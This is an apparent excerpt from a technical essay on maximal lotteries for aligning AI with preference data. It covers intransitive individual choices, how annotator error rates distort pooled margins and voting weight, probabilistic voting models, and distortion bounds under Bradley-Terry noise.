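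The maximal lottery can be a bad choice for someone who does want to randomise. In a simplified version of Agranov and Ortoleva's model of such people, a person judges options by two standards and values each option, or mixture of options, at the lower of its two average scores. A scores 8 and 2, so it is worth 2 to her. B scores 3 and 7, so it is worth 3. If she picks A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time, both averages are 5, which is the best she can do. The table then has 0.6 for B over A, so the lottery always picks B. She gets 3, whereas a model that copied her choice probabilities would give her 5.

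### A preference that changes with the occasion

A person whose ranking varies from one occasion to the next is formally equivalent to an electorate, with occasions in place of people. The probability that she chooses A over B is the share of occasions on which she ranks A higher, just as a population's preference probability is the share of people who rank A higher.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate this with a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. She picks the alumni center over the library on 20 of 30 occasions, the library over the coffee shop on 20 of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni center on 20 of 30. The student suspects that she is irrational, but she simply goes to whichever place is closer to where she has been teaching:

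| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | alumni center | library | coffee shop |
| Wednesday | library | coffee shop | alumni center |
| Friday | coffee shop | alumni center | library |

Every margin in her cycle is 1/3, so the maximal lottery gives each place a probability of 1/3. Each place is nearest on one of the three days, so the lottery gets her the nearest place a third of the time, the same as a fixed choice would. If the student asked which day it was, he could make a separate table for each day. Each table would have a Condorcet winner, and she would always get the nearest place. When a recordable circumstance explains a person's changing preferences, adding it to the prompt is better than randomising over it.

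The frequencies also leave out how much each occasion matters to her. If she has a bad knee on Mondays and doesn't mind walking on other days, always meeting at the alumni center is better for her than the uniform lottery, although the table is the same.

A person with fixed utilities and noise can have the same table as a person whose ranking changes. If each option's noise comes independently from a Gumbel distribution, a standard bell-like but skewed distribution, the pairwise choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. For the utilities 1.0, 0.8 and 0, the disturbed utilities then produce these rankings:

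| Ranking | Share of occasions |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 32% |
| A, C, B | 14% |
| B, A, C | 27% |
| B, C, A | 10% |
| C, A, B | 9% |
| C, B, A | 8% |

As before, A is above B in her ranking on 55% of occasions. A ranking with B on top can be interpreted as a mistake or as what she really wants at that moment. This is why Agranov and Ortoleva list Thurstone's and Luce's models under changing preferences, while others use the same equations to describe errors. Regenwetter and colleagues find the error interpretation unsatisfying when people choose each option about half the time, because it then has to allow error rates near 50%.

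Even if B is sometimes her true favourite, a model doesn't help her by copying Luce's probabilities. A model that always produces A gives her her current favourite on 46% of occasions, while one that draws A, B and C with probabilities of 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17, without knowing her current ranking, does so on only about 38% (0.46² + 0.37² + 0.17²).

### Fishburn's utility for intransitive preferences

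Cycles can arise from combining a person's choices on different occasions, but a person might also prefer a to b, b to c and c to a at the same time. Peter Fishburn developed a theory of individual choice that allows this, and in it a maximal lottery is the person's best option.

Expected utility theory gives each option one number and ranks lotteries by their averages. Fishburn's theory gives each pair of options a number φ(x, y), which is positive if she prefers x to y and larger if she prefers it more strongly. It is *skew-symmetric*, meaning that φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). It is also *bilinear*, meaning that her preference between two lotteries p and q is an average over independent draws from them:

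φ(p, q) = Σ p(x) · φ(x, y) · q(y).

She prefers p to q if this sum is positive. Expected utility is the special case in which φ(x, y) is u(x) − u(y), which rules out cycles.

The sum has the same form as the one that defines a maximal lottery, with φ in place of the margin. By the minimax theorem, there is always a lottery p for which φ(p, q) is at least zero for every lottery q, so she prefers no other lottery to p.

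Suppose φ(a, b) = 1, φ(b, c) = 2 and φ(c, a) = 3. If she holds a, she would pay a little to exchange it for c, then a little more to exchange c for b, and again to exchange b for a. She would then have a again and less money. The three-option formula gives a lottery with probabilities of 1/3 for a, 1/2 for b and 1/6 for c. Against a, this lottery scores −1 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/6 = 0. It also scores zero against b and c, so she has no reason to pay to exchange it.

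This gives one person a reason to randomise, but Agranov and Ortoleva tested a different one. If she prefers A to B, and a mixture m gives A probability t and B the rest, then φ(A, m) = (1 − t) · φ(A, B). This is positive unless m is just A, so she prefers A to every other mixture of the two. In their 2022 overview, Agranov and Ortoleva note that strictly preferring a mixture violates betweenness, the requirement that a mixture of two options is never better than both. Fishburn's theory satisfies betweenness, so it can't describe someone who prefers a coin flip to either of two options, although it can justify the lottery for someone with cyclic preferences.

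A table of choice probabilities contains margins, not values of φ. To use one as the other, we have to assume that

M(x, y) = k · φ(x, y), with the same positive k for every pair.

How consistently she chooses one option over another has to be proportional to how strongly she prefers it. The constant of proportionality, k, cancels in the lottery, so its value doesn't matter. If there is a Condorcet winner, only the signs of the margins matter, so she only has to pick her preferred option more than half the time. In a cycle, the lottery's probabilities depend on the proportionality.

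The assumption could easily be false. Suppose she picks a over b 95% of the time, b over c 52% of the time and c over a 52% of the time. The margins are 0.9, 0.04 and 0.04, so the maximal lottery gives c a probability of about 92%. But she may pick a over b so often only because a corrects a typo in b, which is easy to notice but hardly matters to her. If her three preferences are equally strong, the best lottery for her gives c a probability of only one third.

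Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment included an easy choice with little at stake. One gamble paid 18 tokens on two faces of a four-sided die and 17 on the other two, while the other gamble always paid 17. The average difference was only half a token, or 2.5 cents, yet just 6% of students changed their answer across three widely spaced repetitions. On the four questions without an obviously better gamble, between 39% and 51% changed theirs, although the average payoffs in three of them differed by more than five tokens. Average payoff is only a rough measure of how much a student liked a gamble, but differences in individually estimated utilities didn't account for the variation either. This is also a problem for Bradley-Terry models, which explain choice probabilities by utility differences alone.

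### Do individuals really cycle?

A cycle in one person's choice frequencies makes her maximal lottery random, even if her preferences are never cyclic at any one moment. The experimental literature is mostly about cyclic preferences rather than cyclic choice frequencies.

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps as the prize fell. With the dollar values that Regenwetter and colleagues later used, the first gamble offered a 7/24 chance of $28.00 and the last an 11/24 chance of $22.40. Someone who ignores small differences in probability chooses the larger prize from any two neighbouring gambles. But the first and last gambles differ enough in probability for her to notice, so she chooses the last over the first, and her choices form a cycle.

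Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept eight. Each of the eight chose one gamble from each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other choices in between. He counted one gamble as preferred to another if a person picked it most of the time, and concluded that people's preferences could be intransitive in a consistent and predictable way.

Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed these data in 1985 with a more suitable statistical test and found only one significant violation. A later Bayesian analysis again favoured Tversky's conclusion. Regenwetter and colleagues object to the criterion itself, because the adviser's choices would fail it even though she has a consistent ranking every day. They use the cycle-sum test instead. With five options, frequencies pass this test if and only if they could come from changing strict rankings. Six of Tversky's eight participants had frequencies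 outside the test's bounds, but only one was outside by more than chance could explain.

They also repeated the experiment with 18 students and no screening. Each student made 20 choices for every pair in three sets of five gambles. One set updated Tversky's gambles, another had equal average payoffs, and the third offered prizes such as film rentals and coffee. Only one student significantly violated the bounds, in both cash sets but not in the set with other prizes. In simulations with data from outside the bounds, the test detected the violation 76.6% of the time, so low power alone doesn't explain why it found so few violations among the students.

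We can't infer from these results how often an individual's lottery would be random. The adviser's probabilities pass the cycle-sum test, and the resulting lottery is uniform. In the same story, another student's adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. His probabilities of picking A over B, B over C and C over A are therefore 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, which add up to 2.1, so no mixture of rankings can produce them. But A beats both B and C, so his lottery always picks A.

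Tversky's majority criterion is therefore the relevant one for the lottery, even if it's a poor test of whether a person is rational. The evidence conflicts on whether people violate it. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and report that many individuals violate the criterion in a predictable way. The 2016 paper *Risky decision making* states that recent attempts didn't reproduce the intransitive pattern Tversky had reported. All these studies used gambles chosen because they might cause cycles, so we can't infer from them how often one annotator's judgments of text would cycle.

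Passing the cycle-sum test doesn't prove that someone's preferences are transitive either. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, describes a hypothetical person who answers three comparisons in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and in the other 34 she has the reverse preferences. She is intransitive in every round, but each preference in the cycle has a frequency of 0.66. This is within the test's bounds and almost the same as the adviser's frequencies, and the maximal lottery is uniform for both.

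Birnbaum therefore recommends looking at the pattern of answers within each round instead of adding up the answers for each pair separately. He also doubts the assumption, made in the method of Regenwetter and colleagues, that a person's answers to different questions are independent. His preferred model assumes that a person has fixed preferences within a round, transitive or not, and that independent errors affect her answers. Still, he agrees with Regenwetter and colleagues that the evidence against transitivity is weak.

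Later studies found stronger evidence of intransitive preferences. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, based their lotteries on the fact that the relation "more likely to give the higher number" can be cyclic. For example, a three-sided die with 2, 4 and 9 beats one with 1, 6 and 8 in five of nine combinations. The second die beats one with 3, 5 and 7 equally often, and that die beats the first equally often. Butler and Pogrebna report that cycles can be the most common pattern of preferences over such lotteries. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times as well as choice frequencies to separate preferences from noise in two datasets, and concluded that a substantial proportion of the violations of transitivity came from truly intransitive preferences.

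### The guarantees within one person

Condorcet consistency is clearly useful when the probabilities describe one person's choices. If her answers against the Condorcet winner are mistakes, the Condorcet winner is the best option for her. If her preference changes, she will sometimes want another option, but she is also the one who benefits the rest of the time.

Applied to her records, population-consistency means that a lottery that is maximal for her morning labels and for her afternoon labels should also be maximal for all of them together. The maximal lottery satisfies this if the proportion of morning to afternoon labels is the same for every pair. Population-consistency is a sensible requirement when the division into sessions is arbitrary. It is less convincing if she was tired in the afternoon, because a developer would then have a reason to discard some of those labels rather than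 pool them.

The conditions on near-identical options serve the same purpose when the probabilities describe one person's choices, and they distinguish the maximal lottery from Luce's rule. If we add an exact copy of B to the example with utilities 1.0, 0.8 and 0, Luce's rule lowers A's probability from 0.46 to 0.33 and raises the combined probability of B and its copy from 0.37 to 0.54, although the person has no new reason to want B. The maximal lottery still picks A with probability 1.

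Fishburn's unanimity result also applies to her if she has a ranking on each occasion. If she always picks a over b, all her rankings place a above b, so b gets probability zero. This doesn't follow if her preferences are cyclic.

Participation means that no voter can do better by staying at home, so it doesn't apply directly when all the choices come from one person. The algebra still works if a day's labels take the voter's place, since adding them can't make the lottery worse as judged by that day's choices. But the person has no interest in protecting the choices of one particular day, especially if they were mistakes.

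The usual reason to count every voter equally is fairness between people. That reason doesn't apply when all the votes are one person's answers, because nobody is wronged if the answers she gave after reading both responses carefully count for more than the ones she gave in a hurry.

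## What averaging over inconsistent annotators does to the margins

Most preference data come from many people, each of whom is partly inconsistent, so the labels estimate the pooled probability:

pooled probability of A over B = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n,

where pᵢ is how often annotator i would pick A. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, define it this way and give each annotator their own Bradley-Terry model. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the same average the "expected win rate" and compute maximal lotteries from its margins.

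The majority share is a different average, because it counts a person who prefers A as 1 no matter how often she picks B. More data doesn't close the gap between the two averages. From here on, we assume the developer has unlimited labels for every pair, from randomly assigned annotators, so that small samples don't affect the comparison.

Assume also that each annotator has a stable preference and that her error rate e, the probability that she picks the option she likes less, is below one half. She picks her preferred option with probability 1 − e and the other with probability e. On average, her label therefore adds 1 − 2e to the margin of the option she prefers:

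| Error rate | 0% | 10% | 25% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

The pooled margin is the average of these contributions, counted as positive for people who prefer A and negative for people who prefer B. If all error rates are zero, it equals the margin in the population's actual preferences.

On its own, a pooled probability of picking A puts only loose limits on the share of people who prefer A. If it is 0.6, everyone may prefer A and pick it 60% of the time. Or 21% of people may always pick A, while the other 79% prefer B and pick A slightly less than half the time. A pooled probability p above one half is compatible with any share above 2p − 1. Without information about error rates, a developer can be sure that most people prefer A only if the pooled probability is at least 0.75.

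### The same error rate for everyone on every pair

If everyone has the same error rate on every pair, all contributions shrink to 1 − 2e, and so

pooled margin = (1 − 2e) × margin without errors.

If 25% of labels are wrong, a majority share of 0.6 becomes a pooled probability of 0.55, and a unanimous share of 1 becomes 0.75. All margins shrink by the same factor, so the maximal lottery stays the same, and all its guarantees for the population's preferences still hold when the developer computes it from these labels. For example, if everyone with a consistent ranking prefers a to b, b gets probability zero, even though it wins a quarter of the labels against a.

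Regularised NLHF is an exception. Its penalty has more influence when margins are small, so annotators' errors keep the policy closer to the reference policy. Smaller margins are also harder to distinguish from ties when there are few labels.

Swamy and colleagues tested this kind of noise in simulated control tasks. Their simulated rater compared two trajectories (records of the agent's behaviour over an episode) and preferred the one with the higher true reward. The researchers then reversed each label with probability ε, which lowered the expected margin of the better trajectory from 1 to 1 − 2ε.

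Swamy and colleagues compared their self-play method with a reward model that they kept retraining during the run. Without a reward model, self-play scores a trajectory by how many of the agent's recent trajectories it beats. With reversed labels, self-play did about as well as the reward model in some tasks and noticeably worse in others. They had expected it to be less robust, because a reward model averages out some of the noise. They leave open whether a learned preference model would close the gap.

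The reversals don't change the maximal lottery, so the self-play method did worse because noisy scores are harder to learn from. To reduce this noise, the researchers compared each trajectory with 100 earlier ones, instead of the 10 they used in some other experiments. If ε is 20%, a trajectory that is better than all 100 has an expected score of 0.6 instead of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.08. With only 10 comparisons, the standard deviation would be 0.25.

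In this experiment, the rater is as likely to make a mistake between a very good and a very bad trajectory as between two nearly equal ones, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when some pairs are harder or some people less consistent. Swamy and colleagues also ran an experiment with three options and a preference cycle, in which the self-play method found the maximal lottery almost exactly. But the simulated groups had fixed preferences and made no errors. Reversing labels on just one of the three pairs would have changed the maximal lottery.

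### Some pairs are harder than others

Suppose the error rate varies from pair to pair but is the same for everyone on any given pair. Each margin then shrinks by its own factor, but positive margins stay positive and ties stay ties. A Condorcet winner among the population's preferences is therefore still a Condorcet winner in the pooled table, and the lottery still gives it probability 1.

Other results that depend only on the signs of the margins also still hold. Suppose every option in a group beats every option outside it. A lottery that puts some but not all of its probability on outside options loses on average to the lottery that drops them and keeps the same proportions within the group. A lottery that puts all its probability on outside options loses to any member of the group. The maximal lottery therefore never picks an outside option, whatever the error rates.

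Inside a cycle, however, the probabilities change. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* has an example with three people who rank the colours red, green and blue:

| | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | red | green | blue |
| Second | blue | red | green |
| Third | green | blue | red |

Red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two votes to one. All three margins are 1/3, and the lottery gives each colour a probability of 1/3.

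Now suppose all three people make errors in 25% of their comparisons of red with blue, perhaps because the two shades are similarly dark on the screen, but make no errors on the other pairs. The margin of red over blue falls from 1/3 to 1/6. By the three-option formula, green's weight is the margin between red and blue, so the weights of red, blue and green are 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6, which give probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Green loses probability although nobody has changed their mind about it or made a mistake in a comparison that included it. With 45% errors on the same pair, green's probability would fall to just under 5%.

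The new lottery is not maximal for Ana, Bob and Carla's actual preferences. It selects blue 40% of the time, which loses to red by 1/3, and green 20% of the time, which beats red by 1/3. Its expected margin against red is therefore −1/15, so a randomly chosen person would be more likely to prefer red to the lottery's choice than the other way round.

Even unanimous preferences may not be safe. Suppose three annotators rank four responses as follows:

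- a, b, c, d
- c, d, a, b
- d, a, b, c

All three annotators prefer a to b. Without errors, the lottery gives a, c and d a probability of 1/3 each and b nothing. If everyone errs in 45% of comparisons between a and b, which are nearly identical, and in 25% of comparisons between a and c, the margin of a over b falls from 1 to 0.1 and the margin of a over c falls from 1/3 to 1/6. The margin of b over c is still 1/3, so b now does better against c than a does. The lottery then gives b, c and d a probability of 1/3 each and a nothing, even though all three annotators prefer a to b.

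The guarantees about near-identical options have the same weakness. They require two paraphrases to have equal margins against every other option, but the margins may differ if one paraphrase is harder to read and annotators make more errors on it.

Unequal error rates can also make consistent rankings fail the cycle-sum test, which requires the preference probabilities round a three-option cycle to add up to at most 2. Suppose every annotator ranks a above b above c, but makes 5% errors between a and b, 5% between b and c, and 40% between c and a. The pooled probabilities of a over b, b over c and c over a are then 0.95, 0.95 and 0.4, which add up to 2.3. Equal error rates can hide cyclic preferences. If 90% of annotators prefer a to b, 90% prefer b to c and 90% prefer c to a, the shares add up to 2.7 and fail the test. With 30% errors on every pair, each pooled probability is 0.66, and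 the sum of 1.98 passes.

### Inconsistent annotators lose voting weight

Some annotators may be less consistent than others on every pair, for instance because they work quickly or in a second language. If each annotator has her own error rate e, the same for all pairs, her labels contribute 1 − 2e times what they would without errors. The pooled table is then the same as in an election where she has 1 − 2e votes. Someone with 25% errors has half a vote, someone with 40% errors has a fifth of a vote, and someone who clicks at random has none. If an annotator misunderstands the instructions and usually marks the worse response, her error rate is above one half and her vote counts against her own preference.

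Differences in error rates can change the winner. Suppose 60 annotators prefer A and make errors 30% of the time, while 40 prefer B and make errors 10% of the time. On average, A's supporters give A a net 60 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 24 votes, and B's supporters give B a net 40 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 32 votes. The pooled probability of A is 0.46, so the lottery picks B even though 60% of annotators prefer A.

As long as all error rates are below one half, most guarantees hold for this weighted electorate. If everyone has a consistent ranking and prefers a to b, b gets probability zero. If the same lottery is maximal for two separate groups of annotators, it is also maximal for both together, even if one group is much less consistent. Participation holds for each annotator, because her labels still move the margins toward her own preferences, though less strongly. But the lottery no longer treats people equally.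 A Condorcet winner in the pooled table wins more than half of the voting weight in each contest, and this weight may belong to a minority of people.

Averaging gives inconsistent annotators less influence on the margins. Whether that is a flaw depends on what they are judging. A developer would want careless annotators to have less influence when the task is to find which of two answers contains an arithmetic mistake. But if the task is to say which of two poems people like better, an annotator who is inconsistent because the interface is confusing should get a full vote like anyone else.

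### When a majority loses on a single pair

Error rates can also depend on both the person and the pair. An annotator who is careful in general may find one particular comparison difficult, while other people find it easy. Suppose 60% of people prefer A and pick it 55% of the time, while 40% prefer B and pick A only 5% of the time. The majority share of A is 0.60, but its pooled probability is

0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.35.

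Each supporter of A contributes 0.1 to A's margin on average, and each supporter of B contributes 0.9 to B's. With these two options, the maximal lottery computed from majority shares always picks A, while the one computed from labels always picks B.

For the sign to reverse, the supporters of B must be consistent enough to make up for their smaller number. If m is the majority share of A, B wins when

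(1 − m) × average contribution of B's supporters > m × average contribution of A's supporters.

If 60% of annotators prefer A, errors reverse the result when the average supporter of B contributes more than 1.5 times as much to the margin as the average supporter of A. Errors cannot reverse the result on a given pair if both sides have the same mix of consistent and inconsistent annotators, because the two averages are then equal. This holds even if annotators differ widely in consistency.

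A developer who knows an upper limit on error rates can work out which majorities are safe. In the worst case, everyone in the majority makes errors at the highest possible rate and nobody in the minority makes any. The majority still wins if its share is above 1/(2 − 2e), where e is the upper limit:

| Highest error rate | Majority share that is safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | above 56% |
| 25% | above 67% |
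| 40% | above 83% |

The reversal may be defensible if people choose more consistently when they care more, because the supporters of B would then have a lot to lose, while the supporters of A would hardly mind. Gölz and colleagues prove a guarantee about average utility for maximal lotteries under a model of this kind. *Electoral outcomes with probabilistic voting and Nash social welfare maxima* also assumes a very close relation between preferences and choice probabilities, but the outcome in its election model maximises a Nash welfare function, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. The effect of a pooled vote on people's welfare therefore depends on how their preferences produce their choice probabilities.

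Averaging may also not reverse the majority's preference at all, because picks of the less-liked option, counted so far as errors, may reflect what people want at the time. If the 60% want A on 55% of occasions and B on the other 45%, then on an average occasion 65% of people want B. *A general concept of majority rule* (Regenwetter, Marley and Grofman, 2002) defines majorities in a way that fits this interpretation. It uses a probability distribution over preference relations, and A beats B if the relations that place A above B have more total probability than those that place B above A. The distribution may describe different people or one person's varying preferences, and the relations may even be cyclic. Under this definition, B is the majority's choice, and the lottery computed from the labels matches it. Under a definition that counts each person once by what she usually prefers, A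 is the majority's choice. The labels are the same either way, so a developer who wants to respect the majority has to decide whether to count people or occasions.

### Cycles that appear and disappear

When errors can reverse the sign of a margin, a cycle among people's preferences may disappear from the pooled table. Suppose Ana and Bob, who prefer red to blue, answer this pair wrongly 40% of the time, while Carla, who prefers blue, does so only 5% of the time. The margin of red over blue changes from 1/3 to (0.2 + 0.2 − 0.9)/3, or −1/6. Blue now beats both other colours, so the lottery picks it every time instead of a third of the time. A reversal can also create a cycle. If a beats b and c, and b beats c, the lottery always picks a. If errors make c beat a, the lottery spreads its probability over all three.

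Political scientists have studied similar effects in elections where voters choose partly at random. Enelow and Hinich (1984), in *Probabilistic Voting and the Importance of Centrist Ideologies in Democratic Elections*, found that a model of such voters, who may also abstain, produces a transitive ordering of candidates' ideologies. In their two-candidate model, the best position for both is a weighted average of the voters' favourite positions. Schofield, Sened and Nixon, in *Nash equilibrium in multiparty competition with "stochastic" voters*, write that theory usually predicts convergence to such an average when voting is probabilistic and chaos when it is deterministic. But when they estimated a probabilistic model from data on Israel's 1992 election, it had no unique equilibrium in which the parties converged.

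Randomness in individual choices doesn't always remove cycles from preference data either. In the model of Dong and colleagues, each annotator has a consistent set of utilities, yet the pooled probabilities can form a cycle. In their example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a pooled probability of 2/3. A reward model can't reproduce these probabilities. It makes each log-odds equal to the difference between two scores, so the log-odds around the cycle would have to add up to zero, but here they add up to three times the natural logarithm of 2, about 2.08.

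The annotators in this model could come arbitrarily close to the three probabilities of 2/3, but they couldn't produce them exactly. Those probabilities sum to 2, the highest sum that rankings allow, and a population reaches it only if nobody ever chooses according to a ranking that supports just one of the three preferences. Bradley-Terry choices are equivalent to choices from randomly varying rankings in which every ranking has a positive probability, so the three probabilities always sum to less than 2.

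### Guarantees about picks

A randomly chosen person would pick the Condorcet winner in the pooled table over any given rival more than half the time. When error rates depend on both person and pair, this does not guarantee that most people prefer it to that rival.

Participation also becomes a guarantee about an annotator's picks rather than her preferences. Suppose her labels change the maximal lottery from p to q. If we show her one option drawn from each lottery, she will pick the one from q at least half the time on average. But if she makes many errors on some pairs and few on others, she may still prefer the option from p more often. Population-consistency still holds for pooled tables, because the pooled margins of two groups average to those of the combined group.

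The maximal lottery still respects unanimity under an additional condition. Suppose everyone prefers a to b and, for any third option x, everyone picks a over x at least as often as they pick b over x. Then a does at least as well as b against every option in the pooled table. A lottery with some probability on b would lose on average to the same lottery with that probability moved to a, so the maximal lottery gives b zero probability. Bradley-Terry annotators satisfy the condition because they are more likely to pick an option if it has higher utility, whatever the alternative. The earlier example with four responses violates it because the first and third annotators always pick b over c but pick a over c only 75% of the time.

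Coughlin (1982), in *Pareto optimality of policy proposals with probabilistic voting*, proved that if one candidate's position in an election is fixed, the other will propose a Pareto optimal policy, meaning that no alternative would make some people better off without making others worse off. Electoral outcomes are therefore Pareto optimal whenever the candidates reach an equilibrium.

### Lotteries designed for uncertain voters

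Social choice theorists proposed lotteries for voters with probabilistic preferences long before developers collected preference labels. In 1973, Michael Intriligator studied a rule that averages people's probabilities of choosing each option. *Social preference ordering in a probabilistic voting model* (1975) describes the decision in two stages. Society first computes these averages, then uses them as the probabilities for drawing an option at random.

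One axiom behind the average rule requires that when a person raises her probability for an option, the social probability rises at the same rate whoever she is. The pooled probability has the same property. A change from 50% to 60% in one person's choices counts as much as a change from 90% to 100% in another's, although only the first person has moved from indifference to a preference. Treating probabilities equally in this way gives less weight to the preferences of inconsistent people.

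Fishburn and Gehrlein (1977), in *Towards a Theory of Elections with Probabilistic Preferences*, analysed two-candidate elections in which each voter has an unobservable probability of voting for A. They considered all rules that turn the votes into a lottery, treat voters and candidates symmetrically and never lower a candidate's chance of winning when that candidate gets more votes. With n voters, every such rule is a mixture of about n/2 basic rules, which range from a coin flip that ignores the votes to simple majority. They compared simple majority with the proportional lottery, which gives A a probability of j/n if A gets j of the n votes, and found that each has attractive properties the other lacks.

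With two options, the maximal lottery computed from the votes selects the majority winner, except in ties. Suppose two of three voters prefer A and each vote for it with probability 0.55, while the third prefers B and votes for A with probability 0.05. If they vote independently, A wins a majority about 33% of the time. Under the proportional lottery, A wins about 38% of the time, which is the average of the three voters' probabilities of voting for A.

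The results of the proportional lottery and simple majority differ more as the number of votes grows. If 60% of people pick A 55% of the time and the other 40% pick it 5% of the time, the proportional lottery still gives A a probability of 0.35, while simple majority almost never picks it. The proportional lottery therefore does less harm to the majority when its members are less consistent than the minority. But it is also affected by errors that make little difference under simple majority. If everyone errs 25% of the time, a majority share of 0.9 becomes a pooled probability of 0.7, and the proportional lottery picks the less popular option 30% of the time instead of 10%. With enough votes, simple majority still almost always picks the more popular option.

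## The average-utility guarantee that holds when choices are noisy

Pooled probabilities can put B ahead of A even though most people prefer A. One argument for computing the lottery from them anyway is that a head count ignores how much people care. If a person wavers when two responses are about equally good for her and chooses reliably when one is much better, how consistently she chooses shows how strong her preference is. Averaging her choices with everyone else's then gives strong preferences more weight.

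Gölz and colleagues trace this idea to a 2011 paper by Ioannis Caragiannis and Ariel Procaccia. In its model, each person's utilities add up to one, and she votes for each option with a probability equal to her utility for it. The expected number of votes for an option is then its total utility, so with enough voters the option with the most votes also has the highest average utility. Choices between two responses don't follow this rule, but Gölz and colleagues prove that the benefit still holds in part under the Bradley-Terry model.

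### Utilities, noise and distortion

In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option, and people may differ in any way. A person with utilities u picks x over y with probability

σ(β · (u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The number β is the same for everyone. The larger it is, the more reliably people pick the option they like better. At β = 5, choices depend on the utility gap as follows:

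| Utility gap | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better option | 56% | 62% | 73% | 92% | 99% |
| Average contribution to the margin | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

Doubling a small gap nearly doubles its contribution, but the contribution hardly grows once the gap is large, so a strong preference counts almost as much as a very strong one.

Each person may supply as few as one anonymous comparison, although the total number of labels is unlimited. If someone answers several questions, their answers may be correlated in any way. For example, they could settle on one ranking and answer every question from it.

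Gölz and colleagues judge a rule by its *distortion*, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the rule delivers, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means the rule always delivers the best achievable average utility, and a distortion of 2 means it always delivers at least half of that.

### The bound from two straight lines

Average utility is a linear quantity and the logistic curve is not, so the proof encloses the curve between two straight lines. As a function of the utility gap, a person's contribution to the margin starts with slope β/2 and then flattens. It therefore stays below the line with that slope. It also stays above the line that joins its values at gaps of 0 and 1, whose slope is

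c = (1 − e^(−β))/(1 + e^(−β)).

At β = 5, the two slopes are 2.5 and 0.99. From these lines it follows that a person's contribution to x's margin over y is never more than

(β/2) · u(x) − c · u(y).

If she prefers x, her contribution is at most (β/2) · (u(x) − u(y)), and replacing the coefficient of u(y) with the smaller number c cannot lower this bound. If she prefers y, her contribution is at most c · (u(x) − u(y)), which is negative, and replacing the coefficient of u(x) with the larger number β/2 cannot lower this bound.

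Averaging over people replaces u with the average utility U. Now let the maximal lottery p play against the option y\* with the highest average utility. Its expected margin is at least zero, so

0 ≤ (β/2) · U(p) − c · U(y\*),

and therefore

U(y\*)/U(p) ≤ (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

At β = 5 the bound is about 2.5, which guarantees at least 39% of the best average utility. For large β the last fraction is close to one, and Gölz and colleagues write the bound as (1/2 + o(1))β, where o(1) vanishes as β grows. They suggest that a plausible β is about 4.6, which gives a bound of 2.34 and means people pick their least favourite option over their favourite 1% of the time. They assumed the 1% figure and didn't measure it.

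More noise improves the guarantee. At β = 1, people pick the worst option over the best 27% of the time, yet the bound is only 1.08. But noisier choices also produce smaller margins, so they require more data. In Gölz and colleagues' finite-sample bound, the number of labels needed for a given precision grows roughly as 1/β².

### Why no method can do better

Suppose β = 5 and 1% of people assign utility 1 to option a and 0 to every other option. The other 99% assign 0 to a and about 0.004 to every other option. Each person in the small group adds 0.99 to a's margin over any rival, and each person in the large group subtracts about 0.01. These contributions cancel in total, and nobody has a preference among the other options, so every entry in the table is 0.5. But a's average utility is 0.01, while any other option's is about 0.0039.

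The labels would look the same if a different option were in a's place. A method that uses one comparison per person can therefore only pick that option by chance, and with many options it will nearly always pick the wrong one. The ratio of the two average utilities is 2.53, which equals the bound for the maximal lottery. Gölz and colleagues use this construction to prove that, for every β, no voting rule can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)) when the number of options is large.

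With two or more comparisons per person, a rule might detect *a* by looking for people who keep choosing the same option. The lower bound then applies only to rules that choose an option with probability at most 1/*m* if it loses to every other option, where *m* is the number of options. Maximal lotteries meet this condition.

The loss comes from the curvature of the *link function*, which turns a utility gap into a choice probability. If the link were a straight line, the average choice probability in each table entry would depend only on the average utility gap, so we could calculate that gap from the entry. With a curved link, the entry also depends on how the gaps vary across people. At β = 5, a pooled probability of 0.6 for A over B can come from a population in which everyone prefers A by 0.08, or from one in which 70% prefer A by 0.35 and 30% prefer B by 1. B has the higher average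 utility in the second population, but with only these two options the lottery picks A in both.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that, with at least two options and two types of people, anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the ranking by average utility under any continuous choice model of the kind they study. A linear link is not a real exception, because a rising straight line stays between 0 and 1 only if utilities have a limited range.

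They illustrate the problem with three equally common types of reader:

| | Short summary | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Short and long summaries have an average utility of 1.33, and medium ones have 1. Shirali and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on labels without a separate reward model, favours the medium length. With choice probabilities of σ(u(x) − u(y)), the medium summary is chosen over each of the others with a pooled probability of 0.503, so the maximal lottery always picks it, which loses a quarter of the available average utility.

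### Other rules, and choices without noise

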